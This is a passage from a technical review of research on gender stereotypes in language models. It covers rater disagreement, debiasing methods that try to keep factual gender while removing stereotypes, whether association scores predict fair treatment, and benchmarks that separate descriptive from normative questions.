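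Wang, Bai and colleagues also conclude that harm cannot be the only guide to which errors to fix. In their results, men tended to find it more harmful when the software wrongly detected cosmetics on a man than on a woman, so a developer who simply minimised reported harm would protect the norm that men should not wear make-up.

### Raters from different groups

About 90% of the StereoTales raters were White. Le Jeune and colleagues chose raters from a single country because they expected people with opposing cultural views to give polarised ratings, which would make the results less clear. They accept that the panel will have missed some stereotypes that people elsewhere would find harmful.

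Raters seem to disagree most about texts that mention social groups. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensive language across world regions, found more disagreement about these texts than about texts chosen at random or for their moral content. For some texts, the majority view depended on the region. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that disagreement about harm depends partly on how raters' backgrounds and values combine with the type of content, so it isn't all noise.

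Differences between women and men are less consistent. Women reported more harm than men in the experiment with search results, but *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found no significant difference in how offensive they rated online comments. In that study, Black participants and people over 60 gave higher ratings, and non-binary participants gave lower ones. A panel with equal numbers of women and men can therefore still be unrepresentative in ways that affect the result.

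A fixed threshold for harm, such as a median rating of 4, is especially sensitive to the choice of raters. In *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated how harmful prompts about disability were. They ranked the categories of harm almost identically, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, and each gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability. If the same holds for gender, the ranking of associations may be fairly stable while the number counted as harmful depends on who is asked.

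### Trait words and the parts of a stereotype

The associations in StereoTales link one demographic attribute with another, such as gender with job. The attributes do not include "fragile", "hysterical" or "intelligent", so the ratings do not cover the words that started the debate about PMI.

For *SeeGULL* (2023), a collection of stereotypes about nationalities and regions, people rated about 1,800 words and phrases from −1 (not offensive) to +4 (extremely offensive). "Terrorist" received +4 from every rater and "kind" received −1. The researchers then applied each word's rating to every group associated with it.

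This shortcut would work badly for gender. Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, give the example of "bossy", which may be only slightly offensive in general but highly offensive as a stereotype of women, because it casts doubt on their competence at work. For a useful test of trait words, researchers would ask people about a word like "bossy" three times: alone, as a description of women and as a description of men.

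The framework divides a stereotype into five components: the group it is about, the attribute, the association between them, the people who hold it, and the time and place. The association has three features. Its statistical basis is how closely it matches reality, its impact is the harm it may do to the group, and its salience is how common it is in society or in a model. PMI measures salience in a text or model, official figures measure statistical basis, and the StereoTales harm question concerns impact.

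If statistical basis is only one feature of a stereotype among several, an accurate association can still be a stereotype. Davani and colleagues point out that many Hindus pray in temples, but describing all Hindus as temple-goers can be stereotyping because Hindu practice is much more varied. They also write that "Not every over-represented association is a stereotype", so a high PMI is not enough to show that an association is one.

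Salience and impact can also differ in practice. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) compared people's ratings of how harmful stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people are with how strongly 13 language models favoured Dutch sentences expressing those stereotypes. The correlation was below 0.12 for every model, so harm ratings explained less than 1.5% of the variation in the models' preferences. However, all the items were stereotypes, and a comparison that included harmless facts might give a different result.

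The framework doesn't specify how to weigh its components, and filling them in takes judgement. Davani and colleagues describe women as historically marginalised in the United States, but classify them as not marginalised in their table of examples.

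## Experiments that try to remove stereotypes and keep facts

Once people have said which associations they object to, a developer may want to remove only those from a model. The crudest method is to reduce every gender association to zero, but the model would then no longer give "she" a higher probability than "he" after "The sister laughed because". *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) gives other cases in which a model needs information about gender. For example, a chatbot should use the pronouns a user has asked for, and a model needs information about who is a woman to name the first woman to win a Nobel Prize.

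Researchers therefore try to preserve factual gender in the narrow sense, which covers gender that is part of a word's definition and gender that a pronoun in the text reveals. Their success depends on whether models store this information separately from stereotypes.

### A first attempt in 2022

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, studied two sizes of BERT and a similar model, ELECTRA. They scored nouns with the log probability bias score of Kurita and colleagues, but reversed the sign, so female associations are negative. Averaged over the three models, "queen" scored −1.97, "housekeeper" −2.01 and "nurse" −1.84, while "king" scored 0.94 and "carpenter" 0.87. These scores don't separate words that are gendered by definition from those that aren't, so Limisiewicz and Mareček examined the models' internal representations.

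The researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring". They first hid both "nurse" and "she". Revealing only "nurse" changes the vector (the list of numbers) that the model computes for the hidden pronoun, and they took this change as the stereotype signal. Revealing only "she" changes the vector for the hidden noun, and they took that change as the factual signal. They then trained a probe, a small add-on that rotates the vectors into new coordinates and learns which coordinates carry each signal. The stereotype signal occupied between 18 and 80 coordinates, out of 256 to 1,024 depending on the model.

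One filter erased all of these coordinates, and a more careful one spared any that mattered more for factual gender. These are the results for ELECTRA with the filter on its last layer:

| | Untreated | All stereotype coordinates erased | Factual coordinates spared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared score, 104 gender-neutral nouns | 0.367 | 0.124 | 0.186 |
| Mean squared score, 26 gendered nouns | 1.360 | 0.100 | 0.901 |
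| Correct feminine pronouns | 62% | 28% | 64% |
| Correct masculine pronouns | 68% | 73% | 76% |

The first filter was meant to remove stereotypes, but it removed 93% of the score for words like "queen" and only 66% for words like "nurse". The last two rows come from GAP, a Wikipedia test set in which a person's name usually makes the right pronoun obvious. The model got only 28% of feminine pronouns right there, while its accuracy on masculine ones rose, which suggests that it often defaulted to "he".

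The careful filter avoided this damage in ELECTRA but only halved the stereotype score. In the smaller BERT model, even the careful filter lowered accuracy on feminine pronouns from 71% to 58%. Limisiewicz and Mareček warn that their probe finds only linear patterns, so a model may still contain the erased information in another form.

### Dual Debiasing

The 2025 method, Dual Debiasing, edits the weights of larger models that write text, from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. It builds on an earlier technique for erasing a concept from a model's vectors. If *X* is a vector inside the model and *Z* is the signal to erase, the technique looks for the matrix *P* that solves

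$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX-X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX,Z)=0$$

In words, it changes the vectors as little as possible while removing all linear correlation with the stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that this leaves factual gender intact if two conditions hold. The two signals must lie in perpendicular directions, and they must be independent of each other given *X*. Since they doubt that real models meet the second condition, they add an exemption for some directions. The procedure is as follows:

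1. Put 219 professions with no factual gender into 11 templates such as "The salesperson laughed because", and record the vectors that enter a layer of the model.
2. Do the same with 13 pairs of words that have factual gender, such as "king" and "queen".
3. Split the layer's vector space into perpendicular directions and calculate how strongly each one varies with the stereotype signal and with the factual signal.
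4. Exempt the directions whose covariance with the stereotype signal is below a threshold, normally 0.05.
5. Rewrite the layer's weights so that it no longer passes on the other directions, and repeat for up to a dozen layers.

In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, factual gender was concentrated in a few directions, while the stereotype signal was spread over hundreds. This is encouraging because exempting a few directions per layer (12 to 22 here) from the edit can then preserve a good part of the factual information. The edit erased about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype signal in each layer, but it also erased 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender, which it was supposed to protect.

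To see how this affected the model's answers, the researchers used professions that had played no part in the edit. Annotators had already scored each one for how strongly stereotype (*x_s*) and factual gender (*x_f*) connect it with men or women. The researchers then fitted the equation

$$p(\text{he})-p(\text{she})=a_s x_s+a_f x_f+b$$

The coefficient *a_s* measures how much stereotypes influence the model's choice of pronoun, and *a_f* does the same for factual gender. An ideal edit would bring *a_s* to zero and leave *a_f* alone. The table gives the percentage by which each coefficient fell, calculated from the published values:

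| Model | Stereotype, no exemption | Factual, no exemption | Stereotype, with exemption | Factual, with exemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60% | 51% | 51% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 53% | 47% | 37% |

The influence of stereotypes fell by about half, far less than the 99% inside the edited layers might suggest. One likely reason is that the edit leaves most layers unchanged and, like the 2022 filter, removes only linear patterns.

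The exemption preserved some factual gender information in all three models, but it also restored some of the stereotype. In the 13B model, it preserved 15 percentage points of factual gender information and restored 9 points of stereotype. In Llama 3, it preserved 16 points of factual gender information but restored 21 points of stereotype. Only the 13B model showed a clear advantage over simply erasing less.

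Translation gives a stronger reason to protect factual gender information. English "the doctor" has to become masculine or feminine in Czech, and the rest of the sentence often shows which is right. Before any editing, a translation model's accuracy score was 2.1 points higher for men than for women. Erasing stereotypes without the exemption widened this difference to 17.7 points. The exemption reduced it to 14.6, and a more generous threshold reduced it to 7.2. In German, however, the generous threshold left women with a 10.1-point advantage. An edit can therefore make a model less stereotyped but also less fair to one sex, because the model has become worse at using plain evidence of gender.

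### GKnow and the search for circuits

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested whether a model uses the same internal parts for factual gender and for stereotypes. They wrote pairs of prompts that have the same answer for different reasons. The answer "she" follows from the meaning of "sister" in "The sister is nice, isn't", but only from a stereotype in "The nurse is nice, isn't". Other prompts ask for the gender directly, as in "The gender of the nurturing person is?", where the stereotyped answer is "female".

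The study used 6,992 of the full collection's 91,490 prompts. The factual cues are pronouns, names, words such as "woman" and nouns such as "sister". The stereotyped cues are 40 occupations and about 60 adjectives, including "gentle", "whiny", "ambitious" and "logical". Unlike most such tests, this one covers trait words. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B.

A circuit is a small part of a model's network that does a particular job. Models of this size contain more than a million connections between their components, and only some of those connections matter for turning "sister" into "she". To find the ones that matter, the researchers pair each prompt with a contrasting one about the other gender. For each connection, they estimate how much the answer would change if that connection carried the signal from the contrasting prompt instead, and they keep the connections with the largest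 effects.

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit can produce on its own. To test this, Veloso and Schütze left the circuit alone and replaced the signals on all the other connections. If the model still answers as before, faithfulness is 1, and if half of the original behaviour remains, it is 0.5. They looked for the smallest circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.8. A circuit of 10,000 connections is less than 1% of the network.

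They then tested circuits found for one task on another. In Llama, the circuit for naming the gender of a stereotyped person, such as "the nurturing person", fully recovered the model's performance on the factual task of naming the gender of a pronoun (a faithfulness of 1.0). Circuits for nouns like "sister" also worked well on stereotyped prompts. The researchers conclude that factual and stereotyped gender are "severely entangled".

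The result of 1.0 is less dramatic than it sounds. The stereotype circuit could do better on the pronoun task than the circuit found for that task because the search stops at the smallest circuit that reaches 0.8. Some overlap is also unavoidable, since the model has to produce the same word, "female", whatever leads to it, and may well use the same connections to do so.

The contrasting prompts may have increased the overlap further. For stereotyped prompts, the researchers replaced the subject with a word that has factual gender, such as "woman". The "stereotype" circuit therefore includes the components the model uses to distinguish a stereotyped subject from an explicitly gendered one, and some of these may be components it uses to process factual gender.

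### Switching off stereotype neurons

The second experiment intervened more directly. A neuron is a small unit in a layer that outputs a single number. Some researchers have proposed reducing bias by finding the neurons that contribute most to stereotyped answers and setting them to zero. Veloso and Schütze did this with the 50 neurons that contributed most when the model named the gender of a stereotyped person. They also tried a gentler version in which they set each neuron to its average value. For Llama, the results were:

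| | Untreated | 50 neurons at zero | 50 neurons at their average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the stereotyped answer, stereotyped prompts | 67.7% | 47.0% | 61.5% |
| Probability of the correct answer, factual prompts | 91.5% | 79.9% | 88.2% |
| Factual prompts on which the model preferred the correct answer | 100% | 90% | 99% |

The probabilities are shares among three options: the expected answer, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they". The model answered every factual prompt correctly before the neurons were set to zero, and got one in ten wrong afterward. The gentler version did less damage but also removed less of the stereotype. In both versions, for each percentage point that the stereotyped answer's probability fell, the factual answer's probability fell by a little over half a point.

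The results were worse for OLMo. When 50 neurons were set to their average, stereotyped answers fell from 63.7% to 49.8%, while correct factual answers fell from 90.1% to 57.5%, a drop more than twice as large. Setting just five neurons to zero also caused damage beyond gender, as OLMo's most probable next words then included far fewer pronouns and more verbs that did not fit.

Two control tests strengthen the case for entanglement. Setting 50 random neurons to zero had no significant effect, so the losses were not just the result of altering the model. Switching off the neurons that were on the list for stereotyped prompts but not on the lists for factual ones did not change Llama's preferred answer to any prompt, so the neurons that mattered for stereotypes were the ones shared with factual gender.

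Factual and stereotypical gender signals may still be separable even if they share neurons. Suppose that factual femaleness raises the output of two neurons, while a feminine stereotype raises the first and lowers the second. Switching off either neuron damages both signals. But a method that works on combinations of neurons could remove the stereotype and keep the fact by erasing the difference between the two outputs and preserving their sum. Dual Debiasing works on such combinations. Its partial success suggests that the signals can be partly separated, though its losses suggest that they overlap in these combinations too.

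The evidence for entanglement also comes from only two small models, tested in English, and from closely related methods that trace how individual parts of a model affect its answer. Larger models might separate the signals more, and the separation might differ in languages with grammatical gender.

### How a bias test can hide the damage

A common bias test might not reveal the knowledge lost when these neurons are switched off. StereoSet, for example, gives a model a sentence with three possible completions: a stereotyped one, an anti-stereotyped one and one that makes no sense in context. It doesn't require the model to know that a sister is female. With 50 neurons set to zero, Llama's probability for the stereotyped completion fell from 65.3% to 62.6%, and its probability for the anti-stereotyped one rose from 26.3% to 27.6%. Neither change was statistically significant, but both were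 in the direction that StereoSet rewards.

Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DIFAIR*, designed a test that does. It consists of 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with a gendered word removed. In 984 of them the remaining text shows which gender is right, and in 1,522 it does not. For each sentence, the test takes the difference between the probability of the likeliest male word, *p_m*, and that of the likeliest female word, *p_f*, and ignores the sign. It then calculates three scores:

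$$S=\text{mean}\,|p_m-p_f|\ \text{(gender shown)}$$

$$N=1-\text{mean}\,|p_m-p_f|\ \text{(gender not shown)}$$

$$\text{combined score}=\frac{2SN}{S+N}$$

A model that gives both genders equal probability everywhere gets a perfect *N* of 1 but an *S* of 0, so its combined score is 0. On a test like StereoSet, a model could look perfectly balanced by being certain of the stereotyped answer in half of the sentences and certain of the opposite in the other half. Because *N* ignores the sign, the same model would get an *N* of 0. The combined score still has a flaw, because a strong preference for either gender raises *S*, even if it is the wrong gender.

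The best model tested in 2023 had a combined score of 70%, against 94% for a human. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, shows why both parts of the score are needed. Its *N* was 93%, compared with 64% for BERT, so it looked much better than BERT on neutral sentences alone. But its *S* was only 30%, compared with 58% for BERT. DistilBERT was worse at filling in blanks in general and gave most gendered words a low probability, so the differences between male and female words were small. Zakizadeh and colleagues found that methods designed to reduce bias also usually lowered the models' knowledge of gender.

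Veloso and Schütze ran part of this test on Llama with only ten neurons set to zero. In sentences that show the gender, the average difference between male and female words fell significantly, from 45.6 to 40.3 percentage points. In neutral sentences it fell from 6.5 to 5.8, which was not significant. The combined score from the formula above fell from 0.61 to 0.56. The sample was small, with 49 sentences of the first kind and 63 of the second, but the test detected a loss that StereoSet cannot measure.

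### Which facts the experiments protect

All these experiments use a distinction between fact and stereotype that is fixed in advance. GKnow treats "she" after "nurse" as a stereotype although most nurses are women, so its standard for occupations is gender parity rather than the workforce's actual gender ratio. GKnow's cues don't include "pregnant", so the results don't show whether an edit that weakens the association between "nurturing" and women would also weaken a biological association.

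Some of the sorting is debatable even by the researchers' own definition. The list of stereotyped adjectives includes "feminine" and "masculine", which refer to gender by their meaning. Names count as factual, although Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that guessing someone's gender from a name can be wrong.

The facts about occupations also vary by country. In the preprint of their study, Limisiewicz and colleagues cite 2021 figures in which women made up over 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia but 36% in the United States. A model edited to treat "doctor" as equally male and female would understate women's share of the profession in the Baltic states and overstate it in the United States.

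## Whether association scores predict how a model treats people

People try to remove gender associations from models partly because they expect a model without them to treat women and men more fairly. Researchers have tested this by checking whether a model's associations correlate with separate measurements of how it treats people. The correlation is often weak, and its apparent strength depends heavily on what counts as treatment.

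### Association bias and empirical fairness

Many papers use "bias" and "fairness" almost as synonyms. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, separate the two. They define association bias as a systematic difference in how a model encodes words for the groups a text mentions, such as placing "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man". Empirical fairness is equal performance for the different groups of people who use the system. A phone keyboard that predicts men's next words better than women's lacks empirical fairness, regardless of which gender it associates with "nurse".

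A thought experiment shows how one can change without the other. A program classifies texts as negative, positive or neutral. The population consists of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners, who share a vocabulary of seven words: the four group names and three ordinary words, which might be "bad", "good" and "average". Each group uses the three ordinary words and the name of one other group, always as an insult:

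| Writers | Negative words | Positive word | Neutral word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northerners | "eastern", "bad" | "good" | "average" |
| Easterners | "western", "bad" | "good" | "average" |
| Westerners | "southern", "bad" | "good" | "average" |
| Southerners | "northern", "bad" | "good" | "average" |

Each group uses its four words equally often. A program trained on these texts learns that all four group names are negative, which is association bias against every group. Because each word has only one sentiment, the program also classifies every group's texts correctly, so its empirical fairness is perfect.

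Now a developer tries to help northerners by removing the negative association of "northern", making the word equally probable in all three kinds of text. This doesn't help northerners, who never write "northern", but southerners do write it, and the word no longer gives the program any information about their sentiment. If each text is one word long and the program guesses at random among the three sentiments, it gets a third of the "northern" texts right. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 83% for southerners and stays at 100% for everyone else, so the edit has made the program less fair to southerners.

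The size of the loss depends on how the program guesses. Half of all texts are negative, so a program that defaults to the most common answer would still classify "northern" correctly and nobody would lose, though northerners gain nothing however the program guesses.

Removing the negative association could help northerners if they used "northern" differently from everyone else, for example with pride, because the program would then misread their texts. Cabello and colleagues' In-Group Affinity Assumption is that members of a group use the words for their own group more often than outsiders do, or in different ways. They argue that any causal link between association bias and empirical fairness depends on this assumption.

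They also collect evidence against the assumption. In one study of Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a user was a young woman, so correcting a model's associations with those names would affect how well it works for the fans, not the stars. On Twitter, Democrats mentioned Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans did. The main exception is reclaimed slurs such as "queer", which members of the group use differently from outsiders, but slurs are rare in most text. These examples are good reason to doubt a general rule, but they are weaker evidence about gender because none of them compares how often women and men write words like "woman" or "mother".

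### A test on thirteen models

Cabello and colleagues then looked for the link in 13 models of the BERT generation. They measured associations with 60 occupations, using the log probability bias score and two versions of the embedding test. They measured empirical fairness with a cloze test, in which people had filled in the blank in sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___". Their measures included how often the model's first choice matched the answers of women and of men, and how high the model ranked those answers.

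Cabello and colleagues conclude that association bias is uncorrelated with unfairness, meaning that models with stronger associations do not tend to have larger differences between women and men. RoBERTa-base, for example, had the fourth-strongest skew on the log probability bias score but the smallest difference between women and men on the ranking measure.

They report only whether each correlation was positive or negative, but its size can be calculated from their published scores. If one ignores whether a skew was towards women or men, five of the six correlations lie between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth, between one of the embedding tests and the ranking measure, is 0.61, so on that pair of measures the models with stronger associations tended to have larger differences. With six correlations and only 13 models, one such result could be due to chance.

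The experiment also had little power to find a link. The differences between women and men were all below 2 points on a 100-point scale, so there was little unfairness to predict. The log probability bias score was also an average over occupations, half stereotypically female and half stereotypically male, so opposite skews cancelled, and a model that strongly associated nurses with women and carpenters with men could have scored zero.

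### Errors on text about women and men

In an earlier study, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues examined how models treat the people in the text instead of the users. They trained word embeddings, then made their gender associations weaker or stronger by dropping some of the training sentences or by moving the words' vectors. They put each version into two applications, one that works out whom a pronoun refers to and one that detects hate speech in tweets. They then checked whether stronger associations went with larger differences in errors, for instance between sentences about female and male farmers, or between hate speech against women and against men.

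No correlation held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. The clearest correlation was in the pronoun task, where it was moderate and positive for word2vec embeddings but absent for fastText embeddings.

Cabello and colleagues point out that this result resembles theirs but does not test empirical fairness. A man may write the sentence about a female farmer, so a test of empirical fairness would compare sentences by female authors with sentences by male authors, regardless of whom the sentences describe.

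Later studies suggest that the correlation was missing partly because the measurements were mismatched. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association scores computed on words from the applications' own test data. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even an embedding with an association score of 0 had a difference of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that the correlation depended on the data used to compute the score. An association score that correlated strongly with application errors on one dataset had almost no correlation with them (*r*² = 0.025) when computed on a different dataset.

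Association scores don't agree well with one another either. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, compared several of them and found that the results changed with the test sentence, even between "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there". Across five models, they found no general link between association scores and errors in applications. But one version of the embedding test correlated strongly with differences between women and men when models inferred people's professions from their biographies.

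The correlation can be very high if the two measurements are nearly the same. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four chat models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. They first compared the probabilities of the two occupations as the pronoun's referent, then asked in a multiple-choice question which occupation the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model chose it with a male pronoun than with a female one. The scores from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

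That correlation is high, but both scores come from the same sentences and the same task. As with the labour statistics, a correlation also does not measure the size of the skew. In Llama 3 8B, the average skew on sentences with only one correct answer fell from 28 to 7 percentage points when the researchers asked the question outright. On ambiguous sentences it hardly changed, at 46 and 49 points. The model's associations therefore had most influence when the sentence did not determine the answer.

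### Sentences without gender-linked words

Even if strong associations predict unfairness poorly, weak ones might still guarantee even-handedness. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* with a method called UnStereoEval, which uses the PMI gap to filter sentences. They calculated each word's gap by counting how often it appeared near "she" and "he" in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They then scored each sentence by the largest gap of any word in it, towards either gender, and kept only sentences that scored below a limit, such as 0.65.

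Some of the sentences came from two existing test sets, WinoBias and Winogender. ChatGPT wrote the others from a set of 500 words with small gaps. Each sentence had a female and a male version that differed only in the pronoun, as in "We appreciate that she's here" and "We appreciate that he's here". Six people checked a sample and, on average, judged 97% of its sentences neutral.

A model counted as neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as likely as the other:

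$$\left|\log_{10}p(s_F)-\log_{10}p(s_M)\right|\le\log_{10}1.65\approx 0.217$$

Here *s_F* and *s_M* are the female and male versions of the sentence. If only these two sentences were possible, the likelier one could have a probability of up to 62%. The researchers allowed this margin because no model gives two different sentences exactly the same probability.

The 28 models, which included Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo, were neutral on only about 9% to 41% of the pairs, and 22 of them favoured "he" in the example above. A stricter filter made little difference. On ChatGPT's shortest sentences, it changed the neutral share by at most 1.3 percentage points, though most words in those sentences already had small gaps. On WinoBias, where the filter removed three quarters of the pairs, the neutral share rose by up to 6 points in some models and fell by up to 5 in others. Larger models were no more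 neutral than smaller ones.

A model that has learned the distribution of its training text can still show a preference on such sentences, although Belem and colleagues argue that it should not. The neutrality test, unlike the PMI gap, does not adjust for how common each pronoun is. Suppose "he" is twice as common as "she" in a corpus, and the other words in a sentence have no link with either. A model that reproduced the corpus perfectly would make the male version twice as likely, so it would fail the test even though each of those words had a gap of zero.

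This could explain some of the lean towards men on WinoBias and Winogender, where male-leaning pairs outnumbered female-leaning ones by more than 40 percentage points. It can't explain the results for all of ChatGPT's sentences, because on the shortest ones, female-leaning pairs outnumbered male-leaning ones by 58 points for MPT 30B.

Small gaps can also add up. A limit of 0.65 allows a word to be up to 1.6 times as common near one pronoun as near the other if the logarithm is base 2, or up to 4.5 times if it is base 10. If five words in a sentence are each 1.2 times as common near "she" and their effects multiply, the female version becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the male one. A phrase can also be associated with a gender when its separate words are not. "Water" and "broke" may each have a gap close to zero, but "water broke" often refers to childbirth. Belem and colleagues searched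 their sentences for such hidden patterns and found no obvious ones, so the cause remains open, but a near-zero PMI gap for every word does not guarantee an unbiased model.

### Decisions and stories

Favoring one pronoun is different from making a decision about a person. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 do two tasks in one prompt. It first assigned words such as "wedding" and "office" to names such as Julia and Ben. It then made up profiles of two people and decided, for example, which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management.

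The association score from the first task runs from −1 to 1, and each one-unit increase multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7, averaged over gender, race, religion and health. Because both tasks were in the same prompt, the first answer may have influenced the second. The researchers had also designed the decisions to match the associations. When GPT-4 judged one person at a time instead of choosing between two, its decisions were less skewed.

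A test on newer models found almost no transfer from associations to decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to divide 100 points among possible backgrounds for Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the upper class. The models gave upper-class surnames between 6 and 62 more points for high status than common surnames. They then scored fictional applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed in each file.

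In five of the eight models, the surname's effect on the score was shown to be smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. In the other three, the result was borderline or too imprecise to tell. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but the surname had practically no effect on its decisions. Across the models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20, but with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study is therefore good evidence that a strong association need not affect decisions, but it doesn't establish how often one does. Because the study concerns class, the result for gender could differ.

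The two experiments are compatible if associations matter most when other evidence is missing. The Chilean files contained four kinds of relevant evidence about each applicant. GPT-4 had only the profiles it had made up, and nothing in the task made Julia better suited to weddings than Ben. Sivakumar and colleagues' results on clear and ambiguous sentences fit this explanation.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) went beyond correlation by testing whether changing a model's associations changes its decisions. The researchers trained three open models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities in answer to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They then used the models to classify people by credit risk, employment and income. In most settings, the differences between women and men shrank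 without a significant loss of accuracy. This is the best evidence here for a causal link, but the training questions and the decisions were both about money and work, so it doesn't show that balancing the associations of "fragile" or "hysterical" would make a credit decision fairer.

Association tests may not even predict what a model writes. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared three short tests of gender and occupation with three longer writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English. The middle-sized Llama 2 model had the least skew of the three sizes on all the short tests. On the longer tasks, it had the least skew in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also differed among the longer tasks, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories could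 still write skewed language exercises.

### Harm without a difference in performance

Associations can still be harmful. A model can work equally well for women and men, and score their job applications identically, but still do representational harm by how it portrays them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that the applications they tested only sort text into categories, so they can't cover this kind of harm. Cabello and colleagues still think association bias is worth reducing, to prevent stereotyped text and poor inferences.

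Portrayals may also have effects that a performance test would miss. Lum and colleagues suggest that stereotyped bedtime stories could narrow children's ideas of which jobs are open to them, and that skewed descriptions of imaginary users could lead designers to neglect real ones. They did not measure either effect, and the experiment with mock search results found hardly any immediate change in people's beliefs. A researcher can object that a portrayal is demeaning without showing such effects, but needs evidence from the stories or descriptions that people read, because a score from a short test may not predict how the model writes them.

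## Tests that separate questions of fact from questions of value

Suppose a model completes "The woman worked as" with "a nurse". Whether that is a fault depends on whether the completion should reflect the actual workforce or an ideal one, which the prompt doesn't specify. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who test for bias should specify whether they are asking how the world is or how it should be.

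### Descriptive, normative and correlation tests

Descriptive tests use questions about the world as it is, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation, and these have reasonably objective answers. Normative tests use questions about what should happen, so the right answers depend on a value that the designers ought to state. DiscrimEval, a normative test, includes questions about whether a particular person should get a loan or a job, and treats it as discrimination if the answer changes with the person's age, gender or race. It applies the same standard to questions about going on a date, where Wang and colleagues consider it too strict.

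Correlation tests measure which attributes go with which groups in a model's output. The standard example compares completions of "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as." These tests don't determine whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. Researchers can choose a target afterwards, but they choose different ones. Wang and colleagues list one study that counts any difference between the jobs generated for women and men as bias, and another that counts only differences larger than those in the real workforce.

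The PMI gap fits Wang and colleagues' description of a correlation test, though they do not discuss PMI. The test has no correct answer for the model to give, and the researcher decides separately whether parity or a real-world baseline counts as unbiased. Wang and colleagues consider correlation tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too underspecified to show whether a model recognises differences that matter. For instance, a model must associate women with shopping to recognise the stereotype, even though that association may seem harmful.

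Researchers can follow up some PMI results with more precise questions. For "nurse", they could ask a model which sex is over-represented in the job (descriptive) or whether hospitals should try to recruit men (normative). For "hysterical", they could ask whether the word is more harmful when applied to a woman. A model might answer these questions well and still write stories with the same PMI gaps as before, so the questions can't replace measuring the gap.

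When the aim of a real task is unclear, Wang and colleagues suggest leaving the choice to the user. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, so Google Translate offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor".

### What earlier benchmarks reward

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and asked whether a model that ignored group membership would do well on each. Some benchmarks have parts of different kinds, so the table has 40 entries, including one ambiguous case that is not shown:

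| | Descriptive | Normative | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards treating all groups alike | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| Requires recognising a difference | 0 | 3 | 4 |

They report that 32 of the 37 benchmarks reward treating all groups alike. The top row actually has 32 entries from 30 benchmarks, but the share is about 80% either way. The 19 correlation tests in that row include StereoSet and the word-assignment test by Bai and colleagues.

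One reason for the pattern is that swapping "woman" for "man" in a prompt and checking whether the output changes is easy and requires no knowledge of law or history. But sometimes the output should change. For example, the US military draft applies only to men. A synagogue may also require its rabbi to be Jewish, but Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini generated advice that a synagogue must treat Catholic applicants the same.

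### Eight tests and two scores

To measure whether models recognise such differences, Wang and colleagues built four descriptive tests (D1 to D4) and four normative ones (N1 to N4):

| Test | What it asks |
| --- | --- |
| D1 | Which of two countries has a larger share of a given religion |
| D2 | Which group is over-represented in a US occupation |
| D3 | Whom US law allows or requires someone to treat differently |
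| D4 | Which religious group could more reasonably seek US asylum from a given country |
| N1 | Which of two assumptions about people is more harmful |
| N2 | Which of two phrases is more harmful |
| N3 | Whether a group needs more help to enter an occupation |
| N4 | Who should avoid, or be chosen for, a cultural activity |

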